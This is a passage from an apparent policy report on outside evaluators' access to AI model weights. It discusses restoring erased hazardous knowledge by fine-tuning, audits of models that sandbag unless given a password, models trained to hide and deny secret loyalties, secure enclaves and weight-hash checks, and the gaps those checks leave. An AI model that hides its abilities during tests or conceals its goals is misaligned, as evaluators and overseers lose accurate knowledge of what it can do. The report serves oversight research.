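| 5. Weights on the developer's premises | Run the evaluator's own software on the weights | Results of methods that the developer's tools do not support | Someone could try to copy the file |
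| 6. Holding a copy | Run any test, anywhere, at any time | Whether results hold up after the developer withdraws the model | A leak from the evaluator loses the whole asset |

If an evaluator asks a public model for help with a dangerous pathogen and it refuses, the evaluator learns that the safeguards blocked the request, but not whether the model contains the information. Testing the model without safeguards would show this, unless the model has learned to conceal the information or its developer has tried to erase it.

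Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested eight methods for removing knowledge from a small public model, Llama 3 8B. The model initially answered 70 percent of a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology correctly. The method they rated best reduced the score to 26 percent, about what a guesser would get with four options. The strongest of five prompt-based attacks raised it only to 28 percent, so an evaluator limited to prompts would probably have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Changing the model itself, for example by fine-tuning, brought the score back to 66 percent.

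After the most effective attack, the score was at least 36 percent for all eight methods. The method with the lowest score had damaged the model so badly that it struggled to write fluently. The fine-tuning examples came from biology papers, so the model could have learned some answers from them. But 16 training steps were enough to undo the best removal methods, which suggests that most of the knowledge was still in the model.

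Fine-tuning also helps against "sandbagging", in which a model hides its abilities during a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, describes an exercise in which one team prepared five models, two of which performed badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a secret password. Another team had to find the two. With 160 person-hours, prompts and access to activations, but no training, it classified only one model correctly. It missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three that weren't sandbagging. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it found the sandbagging model it had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly.

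Fine-tuning did better than that score suggests. Training on one correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved honest models too, so the team could not tell which models had been hiding abilities. For a rule based on what a model can do, the true score matters more than the reason the first score was low. Taylor and colleagues caution that models that hide their abilities for reasons of their own may be harder to expose than models with an implanted password.

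The evidence for reading activations is more mixed. In the same study, software that looked for signs of deception in the activations correctly flagged one sandbagging model on many tests, but it also raised false alarms about harmless habits the opposing team had added, such as double negatives.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared access levels on a larger scale. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as secret loyalty to a country, and to deny it when asked. An AI agent then investigated each model with different sets of tools and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior.

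| Tools added to ordinary chat | Runs in which the agent found the behavior |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Unformatted text for the model to continue, with many variations written by another AI model | 58.0% |
| Forced opening words for the model's answer, with similar variations | 51.6% |
| Changes to activations meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

Tools that use the model's internals raised the average from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the models that were easiest to audit, but the benefit mostly disappeared on harder models. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and often failed to use good evidence its tools had produced. A human specialist might have done better with the same tools.

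A higher level of access therefore does not always reveal more. The most successful tool did not require access to the weights, but it did require sending the model text without the usual chat formatting, which many public interfaces do not allow. A developer could allow this at little risk, so the draft attachment lists it as a separate right at levels 1 and 2.

Charnock and colleagues suggest matching the depth of access to the change in the model. Queries may be enough for a minor update, grey-box access would suit a significant jump in ability, and white-box access would suit a step-change or a release that depends on the evaluators' results. They also treat time as part of access. Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators with three weeks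 or less usually have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. A company that granted white-box access for only five days could therefore get little more than a black-box evaluation, so the draft attachment sets a minimum period for each level of access.

### Limiting what evaluators can take away

The IAEA studies some sensitive design documents on the state's premises, and its inspectors walk through centrifuge halls where casings hide the rotors. An AI developer can similarly keep the weights on its own servers and give evaluators a terminal in a supervised room. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards from other industries that would suit such a room, including accounts that expire automatically, escorts, records of every file opened, and a ban on wireless connections for outside devices.

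The size of the weights also makes them easier to guard. If the room's connection let out no more than one megabyte a day, about the text of a long novel, sending out a one-terabyte model would take more than 2,700 years. The limit would not protect the model's architecture, because its description could fit on a page. METR's staff at Anthropic may not see the architecture, despite their employee-like access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

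This restriction may conflict with level 4, because activations come in lists whose length reveals the width of the model's layers. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators can work out similar details from the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word. A developer that keeps its architecture secret may therefore refuse access to activations. It could instead run the evaluator's analysis on its own servers and return only a score, but the evaluator would then have to trust the developer's calculation.

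Under a two-person rule, nobody can open or move the weights alone. Suppose ten people have access, and each has an independent chance of 1 in 1,000 of being willing to steal the weights. The chance that at least one is willing is about 1 percent, while the chance that at least two are is about 0.0045 percent, or 1 in 22,000. The real benefit would be smaller, because a foreign intelligence service could recruit two colleagues, or one person could trick another into approving a transfer.

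The developer's staff can also run the evaluator's code while the evaluator watches. The evaluator then never has access to the weights, but the company sees the test questions and could train a later model on them, even by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training of roughly half of 31 models. An evaluator could hold back some questions for a second round, but the company would see those too once its staff ran them.

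### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected area of a processor that encrypts everything it holds in memory, so that even the owner of the machine should not be able to read it. Trask and colleagues describe how a developer and an evaluator who distrust each other can share one:

1. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret key into it and publishes a certificate that lets others recognize its signature.
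2. When the enclave starts, the chip calculates a hash of the software it has loaded and signs the hash.
3. Each party checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the software both agreed to use.
4. The developer sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in the tests, both encrypted.
5. The enclave runs the test code after both parties have approved it, and then releases the results.

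Each side may also want to hide part of its own code. The system lets a party black out passages that use only operations from an approved list, such as adding two tables of numbers. None of the listed operations can send data out of the enclave.

The UK institute's small 2024 trial with Anthropic and OpenMined used only public material: the old model GPT-2 and five questions from a biology dataset. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), the evaluation took under two hours once the model and data were in the enclave. Anthropic could see the evaluation code but not the questions.

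In a 2026 pilot with real secrets, Google DeepMind put Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its smaller models, into an enclave on Google's cloud. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on verifying AI, tested the model with unused prompts from a benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither evaluator could see the weights and Google could not see the prompts or the answers. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, expect the method to be especially important for sensitive tests, such as those on hacking.

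The evaluators still had to trust Google a good deal. Trask and colleagues write that an enclave's contents stay secret unless the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer collude. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), users must also trust the cloud provider to prevent physical attacks on the hardware. In this pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the developer being tested. Its services signed and checked the report on what the enclave was running, and some of its code was not open to inspection, because rewriting it with open software would have taken too much work. AVERI knew this and accepted it. The pilot is therefore better evidence that Google's weights were protected from the evaluators than that the evaluators' prompts were protected from Google. An attachment could require an unrelated company to host the enclave.

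The pilot was also small, using one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A one-terabyte model would need at least 13 such chips to hold its weights. Trask and colleagues say the next step is enclaves that span many machines. The evaluators only sent prompts and read answers, so the pilot did not test fine-tuning the model or reading its activations.

The enclave adds less than 5 percent to the computing needed, so computing is not the main obstacle. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took the most effort. An attachment could settle much of this once, for all later tests. NIST, the American standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations of this kind to inform voluntary standards. Developers also have their own reasons to build the technology. Anthropic describes running models on verifiably trustworthy servers as one part of its effort to protect its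 weights from theft.

### The theft objection

Developers argue that every evaluator they admit could steal from them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) notes that the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and that owners may need to keep the weights from some of their own staff. Governments also worry about misuse, because whoever steals the weights can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, much as Che and colleagues restored erased knowledge. According to Reuters, the companies fear that embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals.

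The risk an evaluator adds depends on how many people already have access. Six evaluators who are as trustworthy as the employees add 6 percent to the number of potential thieves if 100 employees can reach the weights, but more than double it if only five can. The objection is therefore strongest at the companies that restrict access most, and a company that lets hundreds of engineers copy its weights can hardly use it to refuse six outsiders.

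Evaluators can also reply that they seldom need the weight file itself. They can query a version without safeguards, send the model unformatted text and have the developer fine-tune it while the weights stay on the developer's servers. These forms of access produced the strongest results in the three studies. The objection does not justify refusing this access, although a developer may still need to protect the evaluators' notes, because a list of prompts that defeat a model's filters would help an attacker even without the weights.

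Reuters reports that the companies and evaluators have discussed barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. This would reduce the risk of leaks to rivals. But few people have the necessary experience, and evaluators who have seen several companies can more easily notice when one has weaker safeguards. If the ban applied to individuals rather than organizations, a group such as METR could still send different teams to different companies.

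Charnock and colleagues argue that the benefits of wider access may outweigh the risks, since companies often invite assessments that no law requires. This reply is weak because companies usually gave outside evaluators limited access in those assessments, so their willingness is little evidence that they would let someone run software on the weights.

The objection is hardest to answer for a copy held by the evaluator. A small nonprofit is unlikely to match the security of a large AI company, and a penalty cannot undo the theft of a file. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received an unencrypted copy of a leading company's weights to protect a benchmark. The draft attachment allows access only up to level 5, except for models whose weights are already public.

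If the developer does not keep a copy of a tested checkpoint, evaluators could be unable to repeat the test. METR could not query the main model in the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. The draft therefore requires the developer to keep each tested checkpoint for two years, the same period as for the scheduler and power logs, and to make it available again if it is needed for an inquiry.

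If the developer refuses a request at level 4 or 5 on security grounds, it must name what it wants to protect and offer another way to answer the same question, much as a nuclear operator does under managed access. For example, it could offer an enclave or let two evaluators work under escort. If the evaluators find the alternative inadequate, the regulator decides.

### A fingerprint clause

An evaluator who never holds the weights can use a hash of the weight file as a fingerprint to check that the developer has released the model the evaluator tested. With a modern method such as SHA-256, the chance that two different files have the same hash is negligible. Hashing a one-terabyte file at one gigabyte a second takes about 17 minutes. The hash does not reveal the weights, so the developer can safely give it to evaluators.

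The draft clause has four steps:

1. When the developer chooses a checkpoint for release, it sends the evaluators the hash of every file that the model loads.
2. The machine used for testing calculates the hashes again as it loads the files, in an enclave or with an evaluator watching. Testing stops if they differ.
3. Before release, the developer declares any conversion of the files. Evaluators repeat the conversion on the premises and check that it produces the file the developer plans to deploy.
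4. After release, evaluators pick servers at random and compare the hashes of the files they are running with the recorded ones.

Suppose the developer records the hash on 1 March 2027 and the evaluators test the model for 20 business days. The developer continues training and releases a newer version in April. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much during the evaluation period that the results no longer fit the released version. Under the clause, the hashes would not match, but this would not show how much the model had changed, because changing a single parameter produces a new hash, as does a month of retraining. The developer would have to explain the change, and the evaluators would repeat a short set of tests to decide whether to redo the rest.

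The conversion step is necessary because developers often store a model's parameters with fewer digits so that it runs faster. This changes the file and its hash. The model may behave almost the same, or it may behave worse in ways that matter. Che and colleagues cite research showing that methods for removing knowledge can fail after this conversion, so evaluators should test the converted version too.

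An evaluator can check a server remotely using the signed report from an enclave. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), this means confirming that the signature belongs to a genuine chip, that the hash matches a trusted reference, and that the report includes a fresh random number, which prevents anyone from reusing an old report. The reference must cover both the weights and the software that loads them.

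A large model runs on many chips, and a trusted report from one of them may not tell an auditor enough, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025). Auditors would have to check every chip in a group that runs the model together, and check enough groups to find any running a different version. If 5 percent of the groups ran a different version, checking 59 groups at random would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

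If the hashes match and the machines reported them honestly, the servers checked had loaded the same files that the evaluators tested. A match does not rule out several other changes:

| What the developer does | Would the hashes still match? | What else the attachment needs |
|---|---|---|
| Runs an undeclared model on other servers | Yes, on the declared servers | Job logs, and random checks across all servers |
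| Fine-tunes the model after the last check | Yes, until the next check | Repeated checks without notice, and a duty to report new training |
| Loads a small add-on that changes the model's behavior | Yes, if the clause covers only the main weight file | Hashes of every file loaded |
| Changes the model's standing instructions, tools or filters | Yes | A record of these settings, and new tests after major changes |

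Add-ons can have large effects. Sheshadri and colleagues implanted hidden behaviors in a public model by training add-ons, without changing its original weights. A developer could load such an add-on alongside an unchanged model, and the hash of the main weights file would still match.

The software around a model can matter as much as its weights. Charnock and colleagues note that the tools and instructions around an unchanged model can significantly affect its performance. Suppose evaluators find that a model cannot complete a long hacking task, and the developer later gives it better tools and lets it work for days instead of an hour. The weights would still match those the evaluators tested, but their finding might no longer be true.

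Any mistakes in the evaluation also apply to a released model that matches the evaluated one. If evaluators missed a password that unlocks a hidden ability, as the team in Taylor and colleagues' study could have done if it had used only prompts, the released model would respond to the same password and still pass every comparison.
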